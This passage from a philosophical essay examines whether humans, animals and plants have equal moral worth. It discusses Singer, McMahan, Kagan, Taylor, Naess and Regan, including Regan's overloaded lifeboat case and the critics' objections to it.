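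Both philosophers limit how many people their claims cover. Singer, in *Practical Ethics*, says that his views threaten nobody who is, or ever has been, even minimally aware of having a possible future life. McMahan (1996) restricts his claims to impairments that are both severe and congenital. These limits matter to anyone who fears that the argument puts disabled people in general at risk, but they don't answer the philosophical objection, which applies even if the claims cover only one human being.

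McMahan distinguishes two problems. The separation problem is to find an intrinsic, morally significant difference between all humans and all other animals. The equality problem is to explain how all humans can be moral equals when some have psychological capacities no higher than those of certain animals. He thinks nobody can solve the separation problem, because a threshold of capacity high enough to exclude every animal also excludes young children, and one low enough to include young children should probably include chimpanzees too.

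Some philosophers try to avoid this by appealing to human nature. Rahul Kumar argues that what we owe an individual depends partly on the characteristic life of its species, which for humans includes rational self-governance. McMahan asks why the nature of some individuals should determine how we treat others who lack it. One could reply that every human has an inner tendency toward rationality, even if something blocks it. That is plausible when normal genes for brain growth are present but something stops them from working. It is much less plausible when the genes are defective, and when they are missing there seems to be no such tendency. We would then have to say that two people with equally severe impairments differ in moral standing because of their genes, which is hard to believe.

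One could say instead that the second person might have become rational with the right gene therapy, but McMahan replies that the same might be true of a kitten. He adapts an example from Michael Tooley, who imagined a chemical that would give a kitten the potential to become a rational being. If a kitten had just received such a treatment and we could still reverse it, McMahan sees no more reason to leave the treatment in place than there was to give it. He therefore doubts that potential of this kind matters much.

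In an earlier book, *The Ethics of Killing*, he had tried to preserve at least part of human equality with a two-tiered account of killing. Below a threshold of self-consciousness and rationality, the wrongness of killing depends on the strength of the victim's interest in continuing to live. Above it, everyone has equal worth, and killing one innocent person is as wrong as killing another, however old or unhappy the victim. A later refinement gives those securely above the threshold a protection that can be overridden only to prevent vastly greater harm to others above it. This would support refusing to kill a normal human for the sake of seventeen dogs, or any number of dogs.

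McMahan himself raises seven challenges to the two-tier account and considers all of them powerful. Each of us grew up gradually, for example, so it's odd to suppose that we became everyone's equal at a single moment. It is worse to knock someone unconscious for a year than for a day, because he loses more of his life, yet on this account it is no worse to kill someone who would have lived for decades than someone who would have lived for a few years. If a person will certainly die within a minute, killing him to save someone else doesn't seem as bad as an ordinary murder. A middle tier would make the jump in status less abrupt, but it wouldn't raise severely impaired humans to the top tier.

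Other philosophers think the argument has gone wrong somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes a reply modelled on G. E. Moore's proof of the external world. Moore was more certain that he had hands than of any sceptical argument against it. Some philosophers say we are likewise more certain that all humans are equal, and superior to other animals, than of any argument to the contrary. Eva Feder Kittay, who has debated the subject with McMahan, bases the standing of severely disabled people on a relational view of humanity. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* traces both sides of their dispute to deep convictions about who belongs among our moral equals. This again exchanges modus ponens for modus tollens, but here most opponents of Equal Value share the conviction, and Singer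 has to reject it.

### Degrees of moral status

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks the problem starts with equal consideration. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, he uses "unitarianism" for the view that similar harms count equally whoever suffers them. He rejects it in favour of a hierarchy in which animals count, but less than people, and some animals count less than others. His main argument is that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, and that, unless something special prevents it, we should expect a being with more of them to count for more.

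Singer holds that a human usually has more to lose, and Kagan adds that even an equal loss would matter more if it happened to a human. One simple way to express this is to multiply each loss by the victim's status. If the human has a status of 1 and the dog a status of 0.1 (again an invented figure), the dog's loss of 2.4 counts as 0.24, and it takes 167 dogs to outweigh the human instead of 17. Hierarchy makes the result less startling, but as long as a dog's status is above zero and values add, some number of dogs will still outweigh the human.

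One objection is that this multiplication counts the same thing twice. The human's richer mental life has already made his loss sixteen times as large as the dog's, and now it multiplies that loss by a further ten. Kagan could answer that the size of a harm and the standing of its victim are separate matters. The objection has less force with pain, where the harms can be equal, but hierarchy then implies that the dog's pain matters less than the human's equal pain. Willem van der Deijl and a co-author deny that it matters less in a review essay on Kagan's book, *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, defending unitarianism and rejecting two of the central premises of his case for hierarchy.

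Kagan lists three implications of his view that might worry us. First, there could be beings with a higher status than ours, which he finds humbling but acceptable. If such a being had ten times our status and as much to lose as we do, it would take eleven of us to outweigh it. Second, humans with very severe cognitive impairments would have a lower status than other humans. Third, because ordinary adults also differ in their capacities, some would have a slightly higher status than others.

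Kagan tries to soften the second implication with what he calls modal personhood. A severely impaired human could have been a person, and he thinks this raises her status above that of an animal with similar abilities. McMahan's kitten is a problem for this idea, since in some sense the kitten could have been a person too. Kagan would need to explain why one unrealised possibility counts for more than the other. He doesn't claim that modal personhood gives severely impaired humans full equality.

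He answers the third implication by arguing that moral rules have to suit the agents who follow them. We couldn't work with hundreds of levels of status, or examine every animal's mind before deciding how to treat it. The best rules for us would probably recognise about half a dozen levels and assign most beings to one by species or some broader group. All normal adult humans would share the top level. The rules would make exceptions for striking cases, such as a golden retriever that began to write poetry after taking a miraculous vitamin. They might even put many severely impaired humans on the top level, because we are bad at drawing such distinctions, or because we couldn't bring ourselves to follow rules that ranked them lower.

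This gives egalitarians something close to the result they want, but for a reason many of them will dislike. They believe two people are equals because of something about those people, whereas Kagan offers a rule that is useful because we are bad at judging how people differ. He also says that none of this excuses what we do to animals now, which he calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

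### Priority for humans as humans

Kieran Setiya's *Humanism* (2019) defends a view that both Singer and Kagan reject, that being human is itself ethically relevant. On this view, we have a reason to care about human beings that doesn't apply to other animals, and humans have rights against us that other animals lack. Both claims apply equally to people born with severe cognitive disabilities.

The view deals with both of McMahan's problems, because all humans are human and no other animals are, and nobody is more human than anybody else. It also fits our judgements about the lifeboat better than the size of the loss does, because it gives us a reason to save the 90-year-old, the hermit and the severely impaired human as well as the man with 40 years ahead of him. But it is hard to explain why being human should matter. McMahan concludes that whatever makes us members of our species has no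 moral importance in itself, though it usually accompanies things that do.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar priority in his essay "The Human Prejudice", and Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams's conclusions against Singer and Julian Savulescu. Williams held that it is enough that humans matter more to us, even if they don't matter more to the universe. Savulescu objects that this resembles racism and sexism more than Williams allows, and that the species someone belongs to is arbitrary. Williams replied that racists have usually tried to justify themselves with false claims about the people they despise, while most people who favour humans offer no further justification. That difference is real, but it's hard to see how it helps the humanist, because a racist who stopped giving reasons and said only that his own race mattered more to him would be no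 more justified than before.

Kagan's poetic retriever is also awkward for the humanist. The dog can discuss its plans for next summer, but it isn't human. If we should still treat it as one of us, being human isn't necessary for full moral standing. A humanist can accept this and say that either being human or being a person is sufficient, but she then has to explain why two such different facts have the same moral effect.

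It also matters whether humans get priority because of what their lives are worth or out of a kind of loyalty. If the reason is loyalty, the humanist is rejecting Action, and a human's life may be worth no more than a mouse's. To test this, suppose a Martian is rowing the boat. She owes humans no loyalty, so on this version she would do nothing wrong by tossing a coin between a human and a mouse. Anyone who thinks she should still row to the human needs another reason, and the obvious one is how much the human would lose.

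## The claim that all living things are equal

The Martian can ask how much a human and a mouse would each lose by drowning, because life can go well or badly for each of them. The question is harder even to understand if we replace the mouse with an oak sapling. The oak would lose centuries of growth, but it never wanted to grow and would not notice that it had stopped. Singer would therefore give its loss no weight, whereas Paul Taylor counts the oak as the human's equal.

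### Taylor's case for equal worth

Taylor's theory in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981) has three parts: an attitude of respect for nature, a set of beliefs that makes the attitude appropriate, and a system of rules for acting on it. Schmidtz quotes the four beliefs from Taylor's later book, *Respect for Nature* (1986). The first is that humans belong to the Earth's community of life on the same terms as other living things. The second is that all species, including humans, are parts of a system of interdependence. The third is that every organism is a "teleological centre of life", an individual that pursues its own good in its own way, as a sunflower does when it turns toward the light. The fourth is that humans are not inherently superior to other living things.

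Taylor argues, without claiming to prove it, that anyone who accepts the beliefs about community, interdependence and organisms would be unreasonable to keep believing in human superiority. He thinks we should then regard all living things as having the same worth. But a biologist who eats meat could accept those beliefs without feeling any pressure to think herself the equal of a cow, let alone a plant.

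Much therefore depends on Taylor's separate attack on superiority. People who rank humans above other species usually cite reason or morality. Taylor replies that they are applying human standards to beings with other ways of living well. He puts our rationality on a par with a cheetah's speed, and he thinks it makes no sense to rank a plant lower for not being a moral agent, because moral agency has nothing to do with a good life for a plant. Floris and Porro (2024), in *The Idea of Equality in Environmental Ethics*, object that what is valuable *to* a being differs from what is valuable *about* it. Jumping from tree to tree is very valuable to a monkey, but it isn't what gives the monkey its moral status. Conversely, moral agency might give us a higher status than plants, even though plants have no use for it.

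The step from "not superior" to "equal" is weak too. Schmidtz points out that if we aren't superior to other living things, we might be inferior, or there might be no common scale on which to compare us. VanDeVeer, in *Interspecific Justice and Intrinsic Value*, adds that all living things can have value without having equal value, just as all people have a shape without having the same shape. He prefers a stepped view, in which sentience and rational autonomy both affect how much value a living thing has.

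Louis Lombardi similarly proposed that organisms with a wider range of capacities have more inherent worth. Taylor replied that capacities confer worth only by working together so that the whole organism has a good of its own, and that every living thing meets this condition. This explains why Taylor thinks that worth cannot come in degrees, but it assumes that nothing else confers worth. Anderson (1993) examines Taylor's reply in *Species Equality and the Foundations of Moral Theory* and suggests treating the condition as the minimum for moral standing, so that other values can still distinguish a human from an elm.

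The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess (1973) wrote in *The Shallow and the Deep, Long Range Ecology Movements* that for ecologists who work in the field, "the equal right to live and blossom" is an obvious axiom. He didn't try to derive it from ecology, though he thought ecological knowledge had inspired it. He called his principle biospherical egalitarianism "in principle", and explained that he added the last two words because any realistic way of life involves some killing, exploitation and suppression.

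Naess wrote in 1984 that there is no precise, general answer to how much killing is allowed, but he offered a formula, which Michael quotes: a vital need of a nonhuman overrides a peripheral interest of a human. Under this formula, if frogs need the water in a marsh and we want it for a golf course, the frogs should keep it. Michael infers that a human interest may prevail whenever it is more than peripheral, which would include our interest in most roads, schools and farms.

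### Humans and dandelions

In its sharpest form, critics' reductio is that if every living thing has the same worth, then killing a human is no worse than killing a dandelion.

This version of the argument needs fewer premises than the lifeboat cases. It compares two killings, so it does not need Addition or Action. Instead, it assumes that if two killings are alike in motive, circumstances and effects on others, one can be worse only if its victim has greater worth.

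Suppose one person kills a dandelion for fun, and another kills a sleeping hermit for fun. Neither person was in danger, and nobody will miss either victim. If the victims have equal worth, then either killing the dandelion was as terrible as murder, or killing the hermit was as trivial as weeding. Taylor wants us to take plants more seriously, not humans less, so he would presumably have to choose the first. A bored child who pulls up a row of daisies would then have done something as terrible as murdering several people.

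Defenders of equality usually reply that their view permits some killing. William French accused Taylor and Naess of contradicting themselves by calling all species equal and then letting human needs override those of other species. Schmidtz rejects their view but defends them against this charge. A soldier who kills an enemy to save his own life needn't regard the enemy as inferior, and someone who kills a bear to save her life needn't regard the bear as inferior either. This is a good answer to French, but it doesn't help with the dandelion and the hermit, because neither killer was defending himself.

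Schmidtz finds it more troubling that the view seems not to distinguish between victims. A believer in equality can allow killing for food, because we have to kill something to eat. But vegetarians typically think it is worse to kill a cow than a potato, and if all living things are equal, they are wrong. We would also have no reason to use mice rather than chimpanzees in medical experiments. He calls the claim that mice are the moral equals of chimpanzees "about as insupportable as a conclusion can be".

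He also argues that such rankings are disrespectful as well as false, because someone who ranks chimpanzees as equal to mice or mosquitoes gives chimpanzees less respect than they deserve, and so fails to show the respect Taylor asks of us. Taylor could reply that we don't insult a brilliant woman by giving her the same vote as everyone else. Treating a chimpanzee and a mouse as equals is disrespectful to the chimpanzee only if the capacities that she has and the mouse lacks give her greater worth, which Taylor denies. So the charge of disrespect won't persuade anyone who doesn't already think those capacities matter.

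Still, we can respect living things without treating them as equals. Schmidtz calls his own appreciation of mosquitoes thin and grudging, and thinks destroying something for no good reason is, at best, like vandalism. On his view, the walker who uprooted the dandelion is something like a vandal, while the one who strangled the hermit is a murderer.

Schmidtz would prefer us to worry less about ranking species, even as equals, which sometimes seems to him like a child's game. *Conflict and Comparison between Species* replies that we can't avoid comparisons while species are in conflict. When some organisms have to lose, the advice to respect all of them doesn't help us decide which. Taylor may be wrong to answer with equality, according to this reply, but we need some answer. Schmidtz himself gives a partial answer that compares species. He thinks we may choose mice over chimpanzees for an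 experiment because of what each species is characteristically like, without testing individual animals.

### Taylor's rules for conflicts

Taylor did try to say how we should settle such conflicts. He begins with duties not to harm other organisms and not to interfere with them, both of which other considerations can override. He then gives five principles for cases in which human interests clash with those of other living things. They rely on a distinction between basic interests, such as life and health, and less basic ones, such as education and transport. A set of teaching notes, *Priority Principles (and Duties) of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism*, supplies most of these examples:

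- Self-defence: we may defend ourselves against organisms that threaten our lives or basic health, if we have tried to avoid the conflict and use the least harmful method.
- Proportionality: we may not sacrifice the basic interests of other organisms to less basic human interests that are incompatible with respect for nature, as when hunters slaughter elephants so that pianos can have ivory keys.
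- Minimum wrong: we may pursue less basic interests that are compatible with respect for nature, such as building a library, but only in the way that wrongs the fewest organisms.
- Distributive justice: when basic interests conflict and the other organisms are no threat to us, we should aim at a fair sharing of the Earth's resources.
- Restitutive justice: when we harm organisms that posed no threat, we should make amends in proportion to the harm, for instance by preserving wild land.

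The principle of minimum wrong seems the hardest to reconcile with equal worth. If no better site is available, it allows builders to destroy a prairie dog town to make room for a library, because libraries contribute to civilisation. Anderson asks what it means to respect the prairie dogs here, and finds the principle close to vacuous. His doubt seems fair if we imagine humans living on the site. Nobody who thought the residents were as valuable as the library's readers would kill them, even if she planned to set aside a park in compensation.

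A patient with bacterial pneumonia may take antibiotics because the bacteria threaten his life. According to the notes, harmful organisms don't have more inherent worth than we do, so we needn't sacrifice our lives for theirs. No single bacterium has more worth than the patient, but the drug kills billions of them, and if worth adds up, together they have far more than he does. Taylor must therefore either reject Addition or hold that we may defend ourselves against any number of attackers.

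The drug also kills harmless bacteria in the patient's gut. The requirement to use the least harmful method would favour a drug that attacks fewer kinds of bacteria, but even that will probably kill some harmless ones. If those bacteria were human, taking the drug would be like throwing a grenade into a crowd to stop one gunman, which few of us would excuse. We excuse the patient because we think gut bacteria matter far less than people.

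Taylor's principle of distributive justice applies to the harvest because neither the wheat nor the mice that live in it threaten the farmer. Taylor asks us to take a fair share of the Earth's resources, but he doesn't ask us to starve. He uses this principle to argue for vegetarianism without ranking cows above potatoes. Growing plants for people to eat takes much less land than growing them to feed animals that people then eat, so a vegetarian society would leave more room for other species.

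This argument does not depend on the cow's death. It would give a smallholder who raised a cow on kitchen scraps no reason to eat potatoes instead. If she counted deaths, as minimum wrong suggests, she might do better to kill one cow than to dig up several hundred potato plants.

It is also hard to see how the harvest is fair if the organisms it kills are our equals. Growing a lifetime's bread for one person kills a great many plants, insects and mice. Preserving a wood afterwards does nothing for the ones that died. One question in the notes is whether restitution of this kind goes to individuals or to species. This is awkward for Taylor, because in his theory individuals, not species, have worth.

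**The human and the tree.** Suppose that a flood is carrying away a human and an uprooted oak sapling, and a rescuer can reach only one. Self-defence doesn't apply because the oak threatens nobody. Proportionality and minimum wrong don't apply either, since they cover less basic human interests and the human's life is at stake. Distributive justice requires a fair division, but a rescue can't be divided. Restitutive justice at most requires the rescuer to make amends later. So the principles don't yield Verdict. If anything, fairness between equals supports tossing a coin. Floris and Porro use a coin toss to illustrate equal status when two humans are drowning and nothing else favours saving either.

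Taylor has a better reply outside the five principles. According to the notes, he holds that the duty not to harm wild organisms doesn't include a duty to assist them, because assistance would undermine their wild integrity. If we owe help to drowning humans but not to drowning trees, the rescuer should row to the human. This yields Verdict, but only by adding that humans have a claim to help and trees don't. Wild integrity may be a good reason to leave a tree in a remote forest alone, but it is a poor reason to ignore one floating down a suburban street. Unless Taylor can explain in some other way why only humans have a claim to help, he is assuming Verdict, or something very close to it.

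Taylor thinks his principles let us kill a mosquito or a rabid dog rather than a human, without flipping a coin and without saying that the human has greater worth. VanDeVeer agrees that the coin flip is worth avoiding. But he makes a more general complaint, asking why anyone should assume equal value in the first place and then work so hard to get around the equal treatment it seems to require.

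Floris and Porro reject the equality of humans and trees, but they offer its defenders another way to reach Verdict. They say that equal status gives equal weight only to comparable interests, and that a human who dies loses projects and loving relationships, which a tree never had. This extends Singer's reply about the dog to plants and, like his reply, it gives up the claim that the two lives are equally valuable.

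Taylor can't easily accept the defense that the human loses more than the oak. Projects and love make a life good by human standards, but by the oak's standards the oak also loses everything, and it may lose several centuries more of life than the human does. To say that the human loses more, we need a scale that ranks human good above the oak's, and Taylor rejected human superiority because he held that no neutral scale does this.

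Naess's rule that humans may interfere destructively with other life only to satisfy vital needs is also hard to apply to rescues. Lynch and Wells (1998), in *Non-Anthropocentrism?*, describe a walker in the jungle, an excellent shot, who sees a large animal attacking a human. Most of us think he should shoot the animal without stopping to deliberate, but his own vital needs are not at stake. If the rule also covers the needs of others, it doesn't settle whose side he should take, since the animal may need a meal to survive. Lynch and Wells add that, because humans are abundant and large predators scarce, the walker might even do better to shoot the human. They accept that Naess did not intend this.

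In their view, "it was attacking a human being" is a complete justification, just as "she is my sister" can be a good enough reason to help someone. Naess could say the same, but he would then give humans a priority that doesn't come from his principle of equality.

### Preferring one's own species

The philosopher James Sterba argues that we can give humans some priority and still regard all species as equal. In Michael's account of the argument, if you will starve unless you eat either a chicken or another human, you should eat the chicken. Sterba grants that this shows a preference for humans, but he says it is legitimate because the members of all the species we deal with favour their own kind to the same extent. We would have to sacrifice basic human needs for other species only if they made similar sacrifices for us. Michael adapts this argument to the lifeboat case, where we may save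 the human because other animals also favour their own species when basic needs are at stake.

Michael raises two objections. The first, which he doesn't press, is that a preference for our own species can't explain why we should save the chimpanzee rather than the earthworm. He relies more on the second, that animals aren't moral agents. They don't favour their own kind for moral reasons, so it is unclear why their behaviour should guide ours.

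Sterba's defenders could say that his point is about reciprocity, not imitation, and that we don't owe sacrifices to those who make none for us. But newborn babies make no sacrifices, and hardly anyone thinks this cancels our duties to them. Even if the argument works, it shows only that we aren't required to put other species first, whereas under Verdict the rescuer *must* save the human. If she preferred to save the dog, Sterba's argument would give us no reason to object.

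### Accepting the implication

Defenders of equality usually say that we can regard all living things as equal and still accept that some killing is permissible and that killing one type of living thing differs morally from killing another. In *Species Egalitarianism and Respect for Nature* (2021), Lucia Schwarz calls this strategy deflationary and doubts that it is philosophically justified.

The cases of the dandelion and the hermit give some support to her doubt. Both killings were pointless, so a defender of equality can't explain why strangling the hermit was worse by saying that some killing is permissible. The defender has to find a morally important difference between the hermit and the dandelion. The defender might say that the hermit wanted to live, or that he had rights, but a critic will then ask why this makes killing him so much worse without making his life more valuable. The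 defender may have an answer, but can't simply assert that the difference has nothing to do with worth.

Schwarz suggests that taking the supposedly repugnant implications seriously might benefit the whole debate. It might, for example, lead more people to give up equal worth while still holding that plants matter for their own sake. VanDeVeer already takes this position, and allows that a small insect's intrinsic value may be close to zero. Floris and Porro think that environmentalists would lose little by giving up equal worth, since we can have strong reasons to protect a forest even if its trees are not our equals.

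A defender of the claim could instead accept the implication. She would say that uprooting a dandelion for fun is as bad as murder, and that we fail to see this because we have never taken plants seriously. Her position would be consistent, but she would have to justify eating bread, and it would hardly be enough to say that she had set aside some wild land in return.

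## Equal rights and the overloaded lifeboat

Tom Regan claims equality for far fewer beings than Paul Taylor does, so objections about killing wheat or dandelions don't apply to his view. But he thinks a dog is a subject-of-a-life, with exactly as much inherent value as a human and the same right to respectful treatment. The case critics most often use against this claim is the overloaded lifeboat, which Regan himself supplied.

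Five survivors, four normal adult humans and a dog, are in a lifeboat that can support only four. All five weigh about the same and take up about the same room, and they will all die unless one goes overboard. Futility Closet's *Decision Time* (2011) presents the case as a riddle, without Regan's answer.

Regan answers that the dog should be thrown overboard, and that the answer would be the same with a million dogs. *Regan Answered*, an unsigned utilitarian reply to *The Case for Animal Rights*, quotes his conclusion that "the million dogs should be thrown overboard and the four humans saved". Critics often restate this as a million dogs for one human, which is fair because Regan's reasoning never adds together the harms to the four humans.

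Although there are four humans aboard, the original case is a choice between one human and one dog, because one of the five must go overboard and the other four will live. The case therefore tests Equal Value but not Addition, which is tested only in the version with a million dogs.

### Two principles for overriding rights

Regan normally forbids harming one individual for the benefit of others, so he has to explain why we may throw anyone overboard. He calls the lifeboat a "prevention case", in which some innocent individual will be harmed even if we do nothing. The dog will drown anyway if everyone stays aboard. Nobody has wronged the dog by putting it there, either. In a 1985 letter to The New York Review of Books, Regan stipulates that the survivors are in the boat because, say, their ship sank, and that nobody forced or tricked them aboard. He thinks we then respect all of them by weighing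 each one's right not to be harmed against the others' same right.

He does the weighing with two principles, both of which concern innocent individuals and apply only if there are no special considerations. Edwards, in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth* (1993), gives their exact wording, which comes to this:

- The miniride principle (for "minimise overriding"): if everyone affected would suffer a comparable harm, we ought to override the rights of the few rather than the rights of the many.
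- The worse-off principle: if the few would suffer a greater harm than any of the many would, we ought to override the rights of the many.

In a passage quoted in Abbate's *Comparing Lives and Epistemic Limitations* (2015), Regan says two harms are comparable when they "detract equally" from the welfare of those who suffer them. He thinks death is a harm because it takes away opportunities for satisfaction, so two deaths are comparable if they take away these opportunities equally. For instance, he thinks a woman who dies in her prime suffers a greater harm than her senile mother would by dying.

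Suppose the choice is between one human and a million dogs. On the invented figures used earlier, the human would lose 40 quality-adjusted years and each dog 2.4, so the dogs would lose 2.4 million between them. Regan compares the human with each dog separately rather than adding up the dogs' losses, and in every comparison the human has more to lose. The worse-off principle therefore implies that the dogs should go overboard, however many there are.

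Now suppose we can save either one human or two others, each with 40 years to lose. The harms they face are comparable, so the miniride principle applies and we ought to save the two. Numbers therefore count for Regan as long as the individual stakes are the same. This is consistent with weighing individuals only one at a time, because one of the two humans balances the human on the other side, and nothing balances the remaining one.

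If the lone human is 20 and the other two are 90, the harms are no longer comparable. The worse-off principle then favours the 20-year-old, even over two million 90-year-olds.

The result depends on how strictly we read "comparable". Suppose one man would lose 41 years of life and each of a thousand others would lose 40. If comparable harms have to be exactly equal, we ought to let the thousand drown because the one man would lose one year more than each of them. Regan presumably meant something looser. But however loose the standard is, there is some point where a slightly larger gap makes the number of people in the larger group irrelevant, when just before it that number decided whom to save.

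Regan answers the critics' argument with two denials. He thinks the human and the dog are equals but denies that their lives are worth the same. He also denies that we should save whichever side has the greater total at stake. He needs both, because enough dogs would still outweigh the human if he only made the lives unequal, and the human would be tied with a single dog if he only refused to add up the losses. Together the denials imply Verdict however many dogs are on the other side. They also make saving the human a duty, which James Sterba's argument from species preference could not do.

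### Can equals lose unequal amounts?

Many critics, including the American philosopher Dale Jamieson, think Regan contradicts himself when he says that the dog and the human have equal inherent value but that the dog's death is the smaller harm. A philosophy teacher's notes on Jamieson's discussion, *Jamieson (pp. 116-20) on Regan's Rights Theory*, report that Regan "seems to be giving up" equal worth here. Regan rejects perfectionism, the view that an individual's worth depends on how much of some favoured quality it has, because it would let us sacrifice disabled people for the sake of the talented. Yet according to the notes, he also treats individuals differently because of their characteristics.

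Regan replies by distinguishing the value of an individual from the value of its life, by which he means how much it loses when it dies. When the utilitarian R. G. Frey objected that a person with severe dementia has a less valuable life than a normal adult, Regan answered that he had never said otherwise.

Emergency doctors rely on the same distinction. A doctor who treats a ruptured appendix before a broken finger doesn't think the patient with the broken finger is a lesser person, and she would reverse the order if their injuries were swapped. Regan would also reverse his choice if the harms were reversed. In his 1985 letter he says it would not be wrong to throw a million humans overboard to save one dog, if death would harm each of the humans less than it would harm the dog.

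Lori Marino, in a comment published with Regan's 2004 preface, complains that the worse-off principle seems always to favour humans. She argues that equal inherent value gives us no way to choose who goes overboard, so we must either draw straws or bring in speciesism or utilitarianism. But the principle doesn't mention species, and whether it favours a dog depends on the particular lives involved. Judith Barad-Andrade, whom Edwards quotes, imagined a boat in which it might. The humans are four cynical, friendless assembly-line workers who spend their free time watching television. The dog has puppies waiting at home, loves long walks and car rides, and has recently rescued a young friend from a burning building. By Regan's measure this dog has a better case than most dogs, though a worker's next forty years may still contain more satisfaction than the dog's next eight.

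Edwards raises a subtler objection to Regan, who distinguishes the inherent value of individuals from the intrinsic value of experiences such as pleasure. Death ends both. When the dog drowns, an individual with inherent value ceases to exist, and if inherent values are equal, that loss is as great as if a human had drowned. But Regan counts only the lost satisfactions. Edwards says it is as if the equal inherent values had cancelled out, leaving the human and the dog as mere "receptacles" for experiences, which is how Regan accuses utilitarians of treating them.

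The cancelling seems sound when one human is weighed against one dog. If both lose the same inherent value, and the human also loses more satisfaction, then the human loses more overall. The objection is more serious with a million dogs, because a million individuals with inherent value would die instead of one. To avoid counting them, Regan has to say that inherent value is a status that determines how we must treat whoever has it, not an amount of good that we should try to preserve. Many people think of human dignity this way, and they don't conclude that we should have more children to increase the amount of dignity in the world.

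Edwards also argues that when we can't save all of a group of equals, we should choose between them by lottery. This argument is harder for Regan to answer. Many liberals would toss a coin between the 20-year-old and the 90-year-old in Jeff McMahan's train case. If respect for equals requires that, the dog in the lifeboat should be included in a lottery too. Regan can consistently reject lotteries in both cases, but then he has to send the train toward the 90-year-old without a coin toss.

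Edwards would rather give up equal worth. He points out that the capacities that make a being a subject-of-a-life all come in degrees, and concludes that being a subject-of-a-life and having inherent worth do too. The dog may then be thrown overboard both because it has less worth and because it has fewer satisfactions ahead.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. A village a mile inside the French border is as much in France as Paris is, though Paris is much further from the border. Evelyn Pluhar, another commenter on Regan's preface, suggests that the border here is the ability to care about what happens to oneself, which a being either has or lacks. Edwards could still fairly ask why crossing the border should matter so much when going further past it doesn't matter at all.

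His own proposal has the problem that Regan wanted to avoid, since humans differ in these capacities too. It also doesn't explain the case of the million dogs. Even if a human has much more inherent worth than a dog, it would be surprising if one human's worth exceeded that of a million dogs combined. Edwards still agrees with Regan's answer, and says that a person's inherent worth and a dog's are "incomparable".

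### Comparing human lives

The worse-off principle requires us to know who would lose the most. Steve Sapontzis objected that dogs have the same possible sources of satisfaction as humans. Regan replied in his 2004 preface that rational beings have one that dogs lack, the satisfaction of thinking impartially about moral choices. Abbate argues that this reply also ranks humans against one another.

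Abbate's argument begins with feminist work on the ethics of care, which holds that many women approach moral questions more through relationships and feeling than through impartial principles. If they get less satisfaction from impartial reasoning, Regan's account implies that their deaths are smaller harms. Abbate acknowledges that the evidence for this difference between women and men is mixed, and that anyone can reason impartially. But people can reason impartially without finding it satisfying. She suggests that Regan could avoid the problem by counting the satisfaction of acting from care as equally significant.

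That wouldn't help with Abbate's other example, in which five humans are in the lifeboat. Four are comfortable academics who have studied ethics for years, go to plays and read novels. The fifth is a woman who has devoted her life to fighting the oppression she lives under. The struggle has left her angry, with little compassion and no time for plays or novels. She seems to have fewer sources of satisfaction than the academics, so by the worse-off principle she should go overboard. Regan might say that her opportunities would grow if the oppression ended. Abbate replies that some oppression is inescapable and that its damage can outlast it.

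The example is less decisive than it looks. A life spent fighting injustice may be deeply satisfying, and Regan could treat the five deaths as comparable if the passengers are about the same age. The miniride principle wouldn't choose between them, since one person dies in any case, so they could draw straws. But he can't say this about the woman in her prime and her senile mother, because he chose them as an example of unequal harms. On his view, once harms are unequal, numbers don't matter. The reasoning for throwing a million dogs overboard to save one human would therefore also apply to throwing a million senile mothers overboard to save one woman in her prime. Many people who accept his answer about the dogs would reject this conclusion. Abbate doesn't draw it, but it is a more serious problem for Regan than her example of the academics.

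Abbate recommends that Regan stop comparing the value of lives altogether, but he would then lose his answer to the critics. If every death is a comparable harm, then under the miniride principle we must save the greater number, even if that means letting one human drown to save two dogs. If deaths can't be compared at all, neither the miniride principle nor the worse-off principle applies, and the human has no priority over even one dog.

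Abbate suggests that a new principle could give priority to victims of injustice. This would protect the activist, but it would presumably also put a dog that had escaped from a laboratory ahead of most human passengers. Abbate might welcome that result, since she counts animals among the most vulnerable, but it would still be hard to reconcile with Verdict.

### Boats and laboratories

Regan wanted to abolish all harmful experiments on animals, and Singer asked how he could also throw the dog overboard. Regan replied in a letter that researchers force animals to run risks they would not otherwise run, whereas the dog in the boat is already in as much danger as everyone else.

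Singer, replying in the same issue of The New York Review of Books, imagines a fatal new virus that infects both dogs and humans. Scientists can find a cure only through experiments that kill some of those already infected. Nobody has coerced the dogs into danger, so if it is permissible to throw the dog overboard, it seems that scientists may experiment on an infected dog. Since Regan holds that numbers don't count when the harms are unequal, they should experiment on a million infected dogs before one infected human. A utilitarian would at some point find that the dogs' losses outweighed the human's. Singer therefore says Regan's supposedly abolitionist view permits "literally infinitely more" animal experimentation than utilitarianism.

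In 2004 Regan repeated that bringing an animal into a laboratory to use it for human benefit already violates its right to respectful treatment. Gayle Dean-Bass, who commented on the preface, changed the story to avoid this violation. In her version, a researcher brings her dog to the laboratory as a companion, and everyone there, including the dog, catches an unknown illness. Nobody brought the dog there to use it, so it is in the same position as the dog in the lifeboat.

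Regan probably has to allow an experiment in a case like this. He can still condemn nearly all actual research, in which scientists use healthy animals or make them ill on purpose. Singer himself thinks such bizarre cases have no practical significance.

Regan's emphasis on coercion has odder results in the reversed trolley case, where a human is on the main track and a single cow is on the siding. The cow is in no danger until the bystander throws the switch. Regan writes in his letter that it is categorically wrong to coerce an animal into a risk it would not otherwise run so that others can benefit. This seems to forbid diverting the trolley onto even one cow. He could call it a prevention case, because some innocent individual will be harmed whatever the bystander does. But then he can no longer say that the lifeboat case is special because the dog was already in danger.

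Jamieson, as Singer reports, made a related point about rescue. Before we pull drowning people or animals into our boat, it would be strange to ask whether they fell into the water or somebody pushed them. Yet on the account of Regan's theory in *Jamieson (pp. 116-20) on Regan's Rights Theory*, we have a duty to assist only when a moral agent is responsible for the threat, because otherwise no right is being violated. The notes object that humans surely have a right to be rescued from avalanches and grizzly bears too. (Jamieson wrote a whole article on this part of the theory, *Rights, Justice, and Duties to Provide Assistance* (1990).)

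On Regan's theory, if a storm has thrown a human and a dog into the water, neither has a right to our help. The worse-off principle doesn't imply that we must row to the human, because letting him drown would not override any of his rights. Regan could add a duty of kindness that covers accidents, but he would have to explain why it favours the human. His theory implies Verdict more clearly when we have to throw someone out of a boat than when we only have to choose whom to pull in.

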